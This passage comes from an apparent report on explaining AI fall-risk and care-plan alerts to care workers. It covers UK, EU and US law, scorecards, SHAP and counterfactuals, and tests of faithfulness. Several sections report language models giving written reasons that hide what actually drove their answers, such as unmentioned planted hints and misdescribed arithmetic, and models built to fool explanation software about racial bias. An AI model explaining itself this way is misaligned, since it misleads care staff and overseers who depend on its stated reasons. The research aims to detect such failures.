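The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. They let organisations make significant decisions automatically on more legal grounds than before, but keep tighter limits on decisions that use health data. Nearly every system that advises care staff uses health data, so the looser rules matter less in care than in, say, insurance or retail.

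When an operator makes a significant decision automatically, it must give the person information about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. British courts do not have to follow the ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, because it was decided after the UK left the EU, but they may take it into account.

A decision is solely automated under the new articles if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A care worker's involvement, which operators will usually cite, is hard to call meaningful if she sees only the word "high", has no reason or error rate to judge it by, and expects trouble if she ignores it. The law doesn't require operators to explain the alert to her, but it gives them a motive to do so, at least for significant decisions, because without an explanation she may have no basis for disagreeing.

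The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has published more detailed advice with the Alan Turing Institute, a research body. *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020) sets out six types of explanation. The right-hand column below gives an example of each, using the invented fall alert.

| ICO type | What it covers | For the fall alert |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the decision, in plain language | A fall on Sunday and more movement on three evenings |
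| Responsibility | Who built and runs the system, and whom to ask for a review | The supplier's name, and the senior on call |
| Data | Which data went into the decision and how | Falls record, movement sensor, list of medicines |
| Fairness | Steps taken to avoid biased or unfair results | Whether warnings are as reliable for residents with dementia |
| Safety and performance | How accurate, reliable and secure the system is | 15 in 100 warnings come before a fall, and nobody has checked this here |
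| Impact | What the system and its decisions may do to people | More checks at night, and perhaps broken sleep |

The ICO also separates explanations of the process, meaning how an organisation designed and governs its system, from explanations of the outcome in one case. An operator can prepare most process explanations once, but each alert needs its own outcome explanation, so overnight only the software can supply it.

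Dutch care professionals wanted to choose how much detail to read, whereas the ICO divides explanations into types by subject. The two schemes combine easily enough. The layered alert had no separate rows for responsibility and fairness, though a care worker who disagrees with a warning needs to know whom to tell.

The ICO wrote the six types of explanation mainly for people affected by decisions, but its guidance also covers the staff who use a system's results. It advises organisations to teach these "implementers" the basics of how such systems learn, their limits and why people trust them too much or too little, but this is not a legal duty. The ICO put its guidance on AI under review after the 2025 Act, so an operator should check for a newer version before copying it into a policy.

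### What British governments and care regulators advise

The Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), issued jointly with the Department of Health and Social Care on 20 November, is England's first national guidance on AI across children's and adults' social care. It is non-statutory and mainly for local authorities, although its principles also apply to other organisations that provide social care. A quick guide for practitioners accompanies it.

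News Anyway lists the guidance's themes as governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight. The uses it reports are transcribing and summarising case notes, translating, searching long case histories and identifying gaps in support. All but the last are forms of paperwork, and the Department of Health and Social Care announced the guidance under the title *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026). The accompanying examples would be more familiar to council office staff than to care staff on a night shift.

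The government's leading example came from Swindon, where a pilot reportedly cut administrative time by 63%. Writing up an assessment took an hour and a half instead of four hours, and the average assessment conversation fell from 90 minutes to 30. These figures measure speed, not the accuracy of the write-ups. A social worker who has spent an hour less with someone may also remember less to check a draft against.

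Adult care organisations have had their own guidance on AI since 29 September 2026, when the Department of Health and Social Care published *Using AI in adult social care* (2026). The guidance is more open about the limits of AI in care plans than in sensors. It says there is little evidence so far that generative AI can write truly personal plans, and that a member of care staff "must review the plan to make sure it's accurate".

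The passage on sensors, by contrast, has no instruction to check an alert. It describes systems that monitor movement, sound, vital signs and changes in how a person walks, and predict when a critical situation will arise. It says that such a system, "much like a human", can "think independently and alert care givers". This wording could mislead care staff into treating an alert as a colleague's opinion, when it may rest on a movement sensor and a threshold. The guidance also recommends acoustic monitoring as a way to reduce intrusive checks at night. Residents would probably sleep better, but staff would have fewer chances to notice what the sensor missed, so it matters more that they know how often it misses something.

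This advice reaches staff through local policies such as Islington Council's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in adult social care*, a set of procedures from May 2026. It covers sensors that detect falls and analysis that identifies risks early. It calls for human oversight of decisions and notes that there was no statutory guidance on the subject, "but professional and regulatory standards still apply". The November guidance is non-statutory, so it did not change that. The professional standards Islington refers to are those for registered social workers, and England's unregistered care workers have no equivalent.

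Inspectors from the Care Quality Commission (CQC) have legal powers. CQC's *Artificial intelligence in health and social care*, updated in May 2026, warns that AI can "present untrue information, authoritatively as fact" and that its risks may be harder to spot in some settings. The page is a statement of position, but the regulations that CQC enforces are law. Care organisations must provide safe care, employ enough competent and trained staff, assess risks and keep accurate records, including of decisions about care. None of these rules mentions AI or explanations. An inspector could still reasonably ask how staff know what an alert means, and an operator with no answer might have trouble showing that staff training was adequate.

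Social Care Wales' *AI Guide for social care in Wales* (2025) advises that staff judgement should take precedence over AI and that people should make the final decisions. SSSC, which registers Scotland's care workforce, adapted the guide into *Five key principles for the responsible use of AI* (2026). The Scottish version says workers should check AI recommendations before acting on them, because "AI is not responsible for your actions and decisions, you are".

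This is hard on workers, who can check only what someone has explained to them. When the November guidance came out, Isabelle Trowler, England's chief social worker for children, took a view closer to that of the careworkers who met in Oxford. "Organisations must take responsibility for governing, implementing and supporting its use", she said, according to News Anyway. An operator in Scotland should at least give its staff explanations they can check.

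Scotland's health and care leaders have also issued temporary advice in a letter, *Interim Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (McLaughlin, Dickie and Wallace, 2026). The letter is addressed to the chief executives of health boards and local authorities and to other senior officers, but not to independent care homes.

The UK government's *Guidance for developing data analytics tools* (2024) is for local authorities that develop their own software for children's social care. Its seven chapters cover topics from co-design and communication to data quality, bias, testing, oversight and procurement. This list is fuller than what most care homes have, and a manager could use it to prepare questions for a supplier even though the setting is different. No chapter is devoted to explaining to users why a tool produced a particular result.

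The broadest British standard came from outside government, from an Oxford project that brought together care organisations, people who draw on care, careworkers and technology companies. The Department of Health and Social Care now points care organisations to the project's work. The project defined responsible use of AI as use that supports, and does not undermine or unfairly breach, the values of care, such as human rights, independence, choice and control, dignity, equality and wellbeing. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *AI in Social Care White Paper* (2025) presents these ideas alongside current uses of AI, such as drafting care plans and helping staff who are not native English speakers to write.

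The definition is deliberately wide and nobody can enforce it, but it covers a harm that an error rate doesn't measure. The autistic man who is happiest in his room could have an accurate record of his hours there and still lose some control over his day if staff acted on a warning about loneliness. For choice and control to mean much, he needs to be told the reason for a change in his care and be able to refuse the change.

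### How American law uses explanation as a condition

The United States has no general counterpart to Article 13 or Article 86. Its best-known rule on explaining medical software is an exemption. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that supports clinical decisions escapes regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It has to meet four conditions:

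1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic equipment.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional or gives that professional recommendations.
4. The professional can examine what a recommendation rests on, and so does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The fourth condition gives suppliers a commercial reason to explain recommendations, because a supplier may avoid the cost of device regulation if a nurse can see the data and reasoning behind them. It is also one of the few rules anywhere about showing users the basis for an individual recommendation.

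The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. It now does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. The guidance is not binding and cannot remove conditions from the statute, so the user still has to be a health care professional.

A home care aide without a licence would probably not count as a health care professional. It is less clear whether a certified nursing assistant would. Nursing assistants do much of the daily care in American nursing homes, and states certify them after a course that federal law requires to last at least 75 hours, but they don't diagnose or choose treatments. The fourth condition assumes that the user could reach the decision without the software. Showing an aide that a warning is based on a new sedative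 and a low blood pressure reading does not enable her to judge whether the warning is right.

Software intended to give aides medical recommendations does not qualify for the exemption, so it may be regulated as a medical device. The supplier might then have to satisfy the FDA about safety, effectiveness and labelling, depending on the type of device. But the supplier owes these obligations to the regulator and the buyer, and does not have to give the aide a reason she can use at the bedside to meet them.

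A supplier also has an incentive to describe its product as support for nurses and design the explanation for them, because doing so can let it keep the exemption. The nursing home may then show the alerts to aides, since they are the staff in the corridor. An American operator should therefore find out which staff the supplier designed the explanation for, and treat "for review by a licensed nurse" as a warning if no nurse will review the alerts.

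Many care alerts don't meet the first condition. Trilogy's chest monitor takes continuous temperature readings, so it appears to be a medical device regardless of who receives its alerts. The FDA has long classed even a simple under-mattress alarm for patients leaving bed as a low-risk device. Software that only reads past falls and medication lists is more likely to qualify for the exemption.

A separate set of federal rules covers health record software. Since January 2025, suppliers who want federal certification have had to make 31 "source attributes" available for the predictive tools they supply as part of their product. These are facts about a tool, such as its purpose, the data used to train it, how well it performed in tests and which uses it is unsuitable for. They describe the tool in general, so staff cannot use them to find out why it gave a warning about a particular person.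 In December 2025, the federal office responsible proposed removing these requirements, so buyers cannot assume they will stay in force.

Certification is voluntary, and nursing homes and home care agencies had less reason than hospitals to buy certified record systems because Congress excluded them from the payments that encouraged hospitals and doctors to do so. These rules do not help an agency that uses uncertified scheduling software with an added risk score.

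### The fall alert under each set of rules

In this example, a private care home owns the tablet used on the night shift, and the supplier sells the fall score as a general safety aid, without medical claims. The table sorts the main rules by who would explain what to whom, and its last column gives the likely result for the alert "high fall risk this week".

| Rule | Who explains to whom | About what | Status | Does it cover the alert? |
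|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Supplier to operator and overseers | The system, and how to interpret its output | Binding, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No. Yes if it becomes a medical device that needs outside assessment |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Operator to workers and people affected | The fact that the system is in use | Binding, same dates | No, with the same exception for parts of the article |
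| AI Act, Article 86 | Operator to person affected | One decision | Binding, from December 2027 | No, even if it becomes a medical device |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Operator to resident | One automated decision | Binding now | Very unlikely |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Operator to resident | One automated decision | Binding now | Very unlikely |
| ICO explanation types | Operator to person affected, with training for staff | The system and one decision | Advice | Yes |
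| English, Welsh and Scottish care guidance | Mostly operators' and workers' own conduct | Oversight and checking | Advice | Yes, in general terms |
| US decision support exemption | Supplier to health care professional | One recommendation | Condition for avoiding device rules | Not if the intended user is an aide |
| US source attributes | Record supplier to users | The system | Condition of voluntary certification, under threat | Only inside certified record software |

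Care workers appear in this table only as people to train or people who must carry out checks. No binding rule entitles them to the two things they most need to know, which are the reason for an alert and how often such alerts are wrong. Residents have only slightly stronger rights. In the EU or the UK, a resident can ask the home for a copy of his personal data, which may well include the score, but a score such as 0.18 does not explain why the alert was raised.

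Small changes to the example can change which legal requirements apply. If the supplier starts to advertise the score as an early sign of disease, EU device law may apply, and with it Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act. If a council uses the same score to decide who qualifies for care at night, the system falls under Annex III and the resident gains a right to an explanation under Article 86. If the home puts a registered nurse on the shift, an American supplier has a reason to show what the score is based on. The care worker has the same need in every case, because she still has to decide whether to open the bedroom door.

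An operator can use the contract to fill much of the gap, because these laws don't stop it from demanding more than they require. Before buying, a care home could require the supplier to give a plain-language reason with every alert, disclose the share of past alerts that were right, and notify the home whenever it changes the model. A home with forty beds has less bargaining power than a chain, but it can ask before it signs, and a supplier that wants to sell to hospitals or councils in the EU will have to prepare some of this information anyway.

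## How technical explanations are made and tested for faithfulness

A care home whose contract requires a plain-language reason with every alert can receive those reasons and still get the wrong idea of why the system raised the alert. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language-processing software, distinguishes two qualities that people easily confuse. A plausible explanation convinces its reader, and a faithful one accurately reflects how the model reached its output.

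A care worker can judge on the spot whether an explanation is plausible, because she knows the resident and has seen people fall, but this knowledge doesn't help her judge whether the explanation is faithful. Suppose a model gives higher fall-risk scores to residents whose records staff open often at night. The explanation "unsteady on her feet" would sound right to her, and nobody would find out that the score depends on how often staff check the notes. A faithful explanation would name the opened records, which would sound absurd to staff and probably lead someone to call the supplier.

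### A model that anyone can read

The fall alert in the earlier examples came from a model that added up percentages. Many real risk models add on a different scale, called log-odds, and so does this invented one, which has four yes-or-no factors:

log-odds of a fall = −3.0 + 1.2 (new sedative) + 0.9 (more night-time toilet trips) + 0.8 (recent fall) + 0.4 (missed meals)

The odds of a fall are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 25% risk means odds of one to three. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Adding log-odds, unlike adding percentages, can never push a risk above 100%. The resident in this example has the first three factors, so her log-odds are −0.1, which converts to a risk of 47.5%. The system raises an alert when the risk is above 25%.

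Multiplying the weights by ten turns the formula into a scorecard. A new sedative counts 12 points, more toilet trips 9, a recent fall 8 and missed meals 4, and the system raises an alert at 20 points or more. The resident scores 29. Staff who prefer not to add points could use a rule instead. The rule raises an alert if a new sedative is combined with either more toilet trips or a recent fall, or if all three factors other than the sedative are present. The formula, the scorecard and the rule produce the same alerts.

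The scorecard is the model that produces the alerts, so nobody has to test whether it explains them faithfully. It may still be a bad model. Its weights summarise patterns in old records and don't show that stopping the sedative would prevent a fall. For example, doctors may tend to prescribe sedatives to residents who already wander at night, and the wandering may be what causes the falls.

### Dividing the score among the factors

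A model with hundreds of factors, or one that combines thousands of small decision rules, won't fit on a scorecard. Its supplier can instead attach a feature attribution, a list of factors with a number for how much each raised or lowered the output. One well-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It estimates Shapley values, which were designed in game theory to divide a team's winnings fairly among the players. In SHAP, the players are the factors, and the winnings are the difference between a resident's score and a reference score, usually the average prediction (*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, 2026).

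*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes a calculation that is easy to follow by hand. The factors are added one at a time in a random order, and each moves the result by some amount. A factor's Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible orders.

The method averages over orders because the order in which factors are added can greatly change how much each one contributes. A resident with none of the four factors has a 4.7% risk. Adding the sedative first raises the risk by about 9 percentage points, to 14.2%. Adding it last, after the toilet trips and the fall, raises the risk by 26 points, from 21.4% to 47.5%. Averaged over the six possible orders, the sedative is credited with about 18 points, the toilet trips with 13 and the fall with 12, which add up to the 43-point difference between the two residents.

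On the log-odds scale, the order of the factors makes no difference because this model is additive. If the factors are also independent, meaning that having one makes the others no more or less likely, each factor's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the resident's value (1 if she has the factor, 0 if she doesn't) and the share of residents who have it. In a home where 20% of residents have a new sedative, 30% more toilet trips, 50% a recent fall and 10% missed meals, the sedative contributes 1.2 × (1 − 0.2) = +0.96. Missed meals contribute 0.4 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.04, because this resident is eating properly, which puts her slightly below average on that factor.

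The list depends on the comparison group. The last column below uses an imaginary unit for people just out of hospital, where 60% are on a new sedative, 20% are making more toilet trips, 90% have had a recent fall and 10% have missed meals.

| | Compared with the home's average | Compared with a resident who has none of the factors | Compared with the hospital-discharge unit's average |
|---|---|---|---|
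| Starting log-odds | −2.05 | −3.00 | −1.34 |
| New sedative | +0.96 | +1.20 | +0.48 |
| More night-time toilet trips | +0.63 | +0.90 | +0.72 |
| Recent fall | +0.40 | +0.80 | +0.08 |
| Missed meals | −0.04 | 0 | −0.04 |
| This resident's log-odds | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The resident, the model and the 47.5% are the same in every column. When the resident is compared with people in the discharge unit, toilet trips rank first and the fall contributes almost nothing, because nearly everyone there has fallen. A worker who saw "recent fall: +0.08" might think the system had overlooked the fall. All three lists are faithful, but each uses a different comparison group, so a list that doesn't name its group is hard to interpret. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that choosing an appropriate baseline is difficult.

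To find out what a factor adds, the software has to fill in values for the factors it is treating as unknown. How it does this matters because real factors are rarely independent. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common methods: draw the values at random, draw values that usually go with the known ones, or follow a diagram of what causes what. If the software draws values that usually go together, it divides the credit among related factors. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* includes a case where a factor the model did not use got as much credit as one it did. In a care home, a "medication review due" flag that appears with every new sedative could rank high even if the model never used it.

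Exact calculation also becomes impossible as the number of factors grows. Four factors make 16 combinations, but forty make more than a trillion, so software estimates the values. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), SHAP's general-purpose estimates assume that the factors are independent and that the model is linear, meaning it adds up weighted factors. The invented fall model meets both conditions, but a supplier could print such a simple model as a scorecard instead.

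### Looking for a change that would cancel the alert

A counterfactual explanation is found by searching for a change to the input that changes the model's output. *What do algorithms explain?* (Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues, 2024) uses a spam filter as an example. A few words of an email are altered until the filter no longer marks it as spam, and the difference between the two versions is the explanation. For the fall alert, software would alter the resident's factors and rerun the model after each change.

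| Change to the inputs | Risk | Alert? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | Yes |
| No new sedative | 21.4% | No |
| No extra toilet trips | 26.9% | Yes |
| No recent fall | 28.9% | Yes |
| No extra toilet trips and no recent fall | 14.2% | No |

The software would probably report the single change, "without the new sedative, there would have been no alert". The last row is equally true, so somebody had to decide that smaller changes make better explanations. The search doesn't check whether a change is possible, safe or within a care worker's authority, so it could propose removing a fall that has already happened.

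The baseline does not affect these results. In the discharge unit, the toilet trips would rank first on the attribution list and the sedative second, but removing the sedative would cancel the alert and removing the toilet trips would not. A manager who saw both explanations might suspect a fault, although each describes the model correctly.

A counterfactual is faithful if the software reran the model with the changed input. A language model can write a sentence in the same form without rerunning the model, and the two look identical on screen.

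### Cited records and written reasons

Systems that draft care plans can link each sentence to the record it supposedly came from. Typically, the software searches the daily notes for relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which writes the draft and cites the notes. A worker can open a cited note and check whether it supports the sentence.

A reference may support only part of a sentence. "She fell on Sunday and has been confused since" makes two claims, and an incident form about the fall supports only the first. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) splits generated text into single claims and checks each one. Even a perfect match shows only that the claim is true, because the language model may have produced the sentence from general patterns in its training and attached a suitable note to it. To find out whether the note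 affected the sentence, someone would have to remove it and generate the draft again.

The dementia study also uses a language model in a more limited role, to put another method's attribution scores into words. Errors can enter at two points, because the scores may not accurately describe the model being explained, and the language model may then misstate the scores. For example, it could easily turn "New sedative: +0.96" into "the new sedative is making her unsteady", a medical claim that the attribution method did not calculate.

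Perhaps more often, the language model that makes a recommendation also writes the reason for it. Many such models write out steps before they give an answer, a technique known as chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers examined the internal workings of one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59. Part of the calculation resembled looking up an approximate answer in a table. When asked how it got the result, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one, and did not mention the lookup.

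Barez and colleagues consider a chain of thought faithful only if its stated steps affect the answer, it includes every important cause of the answer, and its reasoning is sound. It doesn't have to cover every internal calculation. They apply the soundness condition less strictly, since a model can itself reason badly.

### How researchers test an explanation

Outsiders usually can't inspect a commercial language model, and even if they could, its billions of internal numbers would be hard to interpret. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) describes the usual workaround, which is to change the input and observe the output.

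The simplest such test is to remove a factor that the explanation names and see whether the result changes. In the invented fall model, deleting the sedative does change the result. Deleting the toilet trips cuts the risk from 47.5% to 26.9% but leaves the alert in place, so a tester who recorded only "alert" or "no alert" would wrongly conclude that the toilet trips did not matter.

The effects of removal are even harder to interpret in language models. Barez and colleagues point out that a model can often reach the same answer by several routes and use another when one is blocked. Deleting text may also leave an input unlike anything the model normally receives, which alone may change the answer. Removal can therefore make a reason look less or more important than it was.

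Testers can also give the model nearly identical cases. Rewording a note should change neither the recommendation nor the reasons for it. In one example from *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave a model an exam question about a newborn with a heart defect. They then had the question reworded three times, with instructions to keep every clinical detail, and the model gave a different diagnosis for one of the rewordings.

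Language models can give different answers to the same input, so *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues against treating one run as definitive evidence. Before changing the input, a tester should run the original case several times. Otherwise, she could mistake ordinary variation for the effect of her change.

Attribution methods such as SHAP rely on slightly altered cases, and in 2020 Slack and colleagues showed how a dishonest developer could exploit this. They built models that discriminated by race on real people's records but not on the artificial cases that the explanation software generated, so the resulting explanations could leave race out.

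Another test, which requires access to the model, replaces its learned weights with random numbers. A faithful explanation should then change, because it now describes a different model. Adebayo and colleagues tried this in 2018 on methods that highlight the parts of a picture an image model relied on, and some popular methods still highlighted much the same parts. If a supplier randomised its fall model this way and the screen still showed "because of a new sedative", the sentence would probably be coming from a template.

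Comparing two explanation methods is easier, but the result is harder to use. Krishna and colleagues reported in 2022 that popular methods often disagreed about which factors mattered most, and that practitioners had no principled way to resolve the disagreements. The two methods in Rahman and colleagues' intensive care prototype disagreed in the same way. As the sedative and toilet-trip examples showed, methods can disagree when neither is wrong, and two methods that share an assumption can agree and both be wrong. A disagreement is a good reason to ask the supplier what each method measures.

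### Whether language models' reasons match what drove their answers

Almost all the evidence on written reasons in health comes from medical exam questions, which are tidier than a care home's daily notes. Each question has a known correct answer, and researchers can easily run thousands of variations.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Each model had to give up to five reasoning steps and copy the words from the question that each step relied on. The researchers then blacked out the words for one step at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time.

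An exam question usually contains several clues to the same diagnosis, so removing one may not change the answer, just as removing the toilet trips didn't cancel the fall alert. The result therefore doesn't mean that 90% of the steps were invented, and the researchers call single removals a lower bound. They also found that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right ones wrong, but GPT-5 had only eight wrong answers to correct.

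Their experiment with hints is harder to dismiss. The researchers added a line to each question naming a wrong option as the correct one. The models then chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and accuracy fell by at least 65 percentage points. GPT-5's and Gemini's explanations almost never mentioned the hint. Claude's mentioned it in about half the cases, though Claude chose the wrong option about as often as the others. A remark in a care record, such as "probably just tired", might also act as a hint. If it did, a worker could read a medical argument for the recommendation and see no sign that a colleague's guess had influenced it.

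Five doctors and ten laypeople also rated the three models' replies to 30 questions that members of the public had posted online. The doctors rated some models clearly higher than others, but the laypeople rated all three about equally well. Half the laypeople were undergraduates, so the group can't represent care staff. Still, their ratings are what one would expect from people who can judge only whether an answer sounds right.

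Bolla and colleagues tested six models on 150 questions. Each model listed five clinical concepts behind its answer, and removing a concept from the question changed the answer 23.3% of the time. Removing a symptom changed it less often, 19.2% of the time, which is a problem for care because care workers mostly record symptoms. When the researchers asked the same question ten times, a model's lists of concepts hardly overlapped, even if its answer stayed the same. Two workers who opened the same recommendation an hour apart could therefore read different reasons for it.

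The researchers emphasize that removal changed wrong answers more often than right ones, 40% of the time against 21%. They suggest that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and add the reasons afterwards. Another possible explanation is that models get questions wrong when they are unsure, and any edit can change an unsure model's answer. The preprint also needs some caution because its tables are inconsistent in places. Its worked example also counts "DiGeorge syndrome" among the concepts that mattered, although this was the model's own diagnosis and isn't in the case as printed.

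Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted sentences from the models' reasoning and left the question unchanged. Results varied widely across the 16 models. On medical questions, removing a step changed Claude Opus 4.6's answer less than 2% of the time, OpenAI's o4-mini's 24% of the time and the reasoning version of Grok-4's 48% of the time. On school arithmetic, it changed o4-mini's answer 88% of the time. This is a preprint by two people, and its exact numbers may not hold up, but *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) also found that faithfulness depends heavily on the model and the task. A supplier's test results may therefore no longer apply after the supplier switches to a newer language model.

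Better instructions don't seem to make explanations much more faithful. When Basu and Chakraborty told one model to explain why each step was necessary, it wrote more steps, but the share that affected the answer rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

Some results show much higher faithfulness. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) altered the internal activity corresponding to each reasoning step that a small model, Qwen3-4B, had written, and found that 76.9% of the steps influenced the answer. The ordinary test, which edits only the text, gave 88.2% on the same problems and so overstated faithfulness. The study used problems in which each step builds on the one before, so the model had to work through them. A model may recognise a textbook illness without needing the steps and write them anyway. Care recommendations probably include both kinds of problem, but nobody has measured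 the proportion of each.

#### What the explanations leave out

An explanation can give true reasons and still leave out the deciding factor. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, by then an old model, which of two people was better qualified for a nursing job. It chose a 26-year-old woman over a 54-year-old man 74% of the time, and its explanations cited age, skills and personality. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' sexes, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. None of the explanations in either version mentioned sex. The swap revealed a bias that reading the explanations one by one would not have, and such a test takes a few minutes.

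Newer models often produce a long working text before a short answer, and a care worker would normally see only the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 such models. In 55.4% of them, the working text mentioned the hint but the answer didn't. In another 11.8%, neither mentioned it.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that researchers are too quick to call an explanation unfaithful because it leaves something out. They argue that any short text omits things, and that an incomplete account may be accurate as far as it goes. In some models, more than half of the explanations that failed a hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Models also mentioned the hint more often when allowed more computation, at rates of up to 90% in some settings. The distinction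 between incomplete and unfaithful explanations is fair, but it is little help to a care worker whose tablet has room for two sentences, because she can't check a deciding factor they leave out.

The best evidence in favour of written reasons comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do next. For instance, a model would judge whether a patient had heart disease and explain its answer. Other models then predicted its answer for a similar patient who differed in one or two details, with and without the explanation. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the explanations cut the predictors' mistakes by 11% to 37%. They also helped more than explanations written by a different model, even a stronger one, which suggests they contain some information about the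 model's workings that other models lack.

However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. For the leading models, the rate was about 7%. If that rate carried over to care homes, which is untested, about three in every 40 explained recommendations would come with a misleading reason, and staff would have no obvious way to tell which ones.

Suppliers may offer other evidence, such as ratings from a panel of nurses who found the explanations clear and clinically sound. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) explains that an answer can be correct and its reasoning complete even though the reasoning did not produce the answer. Raters see only the text, so they can judge whether an explanation is plausible but not whether it is faithful. Some researchers also confuse the two. Barez and colleagues had a language model sort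 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, then checked the medical ones more closely. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 relied on the written steps as a true account of how the model worked.

### The case for using only readable models

One alternative is to use readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. Rudin (2018) argued for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, with examples from criminal justice, healthcare and electricity supply. She reasoned that an explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would itself be a readable model, so the opaque one would be unnecessary, and that any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the reader doesn't know which cases those are.

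Rudin argues that matching a model's outputs doesn't make an explanation faithful, because the explanation can predict those outputs correctly from factors the model never uses. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists built a simple model that imitated COMPAS, found that race mattered in their imitation, and said that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replied that COMPAS might not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history in the data.

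She also disputes that readable models are less accurate, at least when the data are meaningful facts in a table. In her work on failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods she compared on a fixed set of data differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped her team find errors in the data, which improved the predictions more than a cleverer method would have. She also cites a model with three short rules about age and past crimes that predicts re-arrest as well as COMPAS does.

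Two of Rudin's lesser points apply especially to care homes. The first is that people who use a score often have information it lacks, and they can only combine the two sensibly if they know what the score already includes. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't realise this. A worker using the fall scorecard could see at once that it ignores loose slippers. The second is that a score with many inputs is prone to typing errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, and if people mistype 1% of them, over half of all forms will contain a mistake. Care staff often fill in records at the end of a long shift, but a wrong entry on a four-line scorecard is easy to spot.

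Rudin's opponents argue from the accuracy of complex models. Lundberg and Lee developed SHAP because, they wrote, the most accurate models for large modern datasets are often too complex even for experts to interpret. A supplier can test whether its own product needs that complexity by fitting a scorecard to the same records and reporting how many more falls the complex model predicts at the same number of alerts. If the difference is one fall a year, a manager may well prefer the scorecard. Suppliers have little reason to volunteer the comparison because, as Rudin notes, it is hard to make money from a model that a customer could copy onto a card.

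Renftle and colleagues quote Erasmus and co-authors, who argued in 2021 that complex medical AI systems are just as explainable as simple ones by the standards of the philosophy of science. That may be true for someone with the training and time to study them. Renftle and colleagues take the more modest view that explanation software can answer only the question of how to represent a model as a simple function of things people understand. Depending on the model, this may be trivial, difficult or impossible.

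An explanation of an opaque model can leave out detail and still be useful, so the claim that every such explanation must be wrong also proves less than it seems to. Barez and colleagues draw on similar work by the philosopher Will Fleisher, who argued that a simplified account of a model's causes can be enough to understand the model. The simplification should not leave out anything that would change the decision, and the removal and swap tests can help to find such omissions.

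The most practical objection to choosing readable models is that none exist for some jobs. Rudin's argument about accuracy is strongest for data in tables and weaker for sound recordings, movement sensors and free text, although she expects developers can build some readability into image models too. Barez and colleagues share her preference in principle, but report that language models built to be easier to inspect perform worse, and that matching the performance of ordinary ones would require models too large to be practical at present. A care home that wants software to draft its care plans will therefore have to accept a model that its staff and outside experts cannot read.

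A supplier that wants to use an opaque model for a fall score based on a handful of recorded facts should have to show what the home gains. An opaque model can also be combined with a scorecard. A language model could search the daily notes for mentions of missed meals or extra toilet trips and link each one to its note, and the scorecard could then calculate the score. The worker would only need to check the language model's findings, by opening the linked notes.

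## From a technical reason to something staff can do

The fall scorecard is faithful because it is the model itself. Even so, the night-shift care worker can see that the resident has 29 points for a new sedative, more night-time toilet trips and a recent fall, believe all of it, and still not know what to do next.

An explanation is actionable if the worker who receives it can act on it within her role, time and authority. Telling the right person counts as acting, and so does leaving things as they are for a good reason. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) separates actionability from plausibility, faithfulness, factual truth and agreement with professional knowledge, and an explanation can have one of these qualities but lack another.

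By their test, an explanation is actionable if it supports a responsible, informed decision. For care staff, it also matters who makes that decision. A GP at noon can act on "She started a sedative on Monday" much more easily than a care worker can at three in the morning.

### What a worker can do about each factor

The entry about Sunday's fall is useful if it sends the worker to the incident form, even though nobody can undo the fall. The form may show that the resident slipped in her socks on the way to the toilet. The worker can then put slippers by the bed and look for pain or bruising that nobody noticed at the time.

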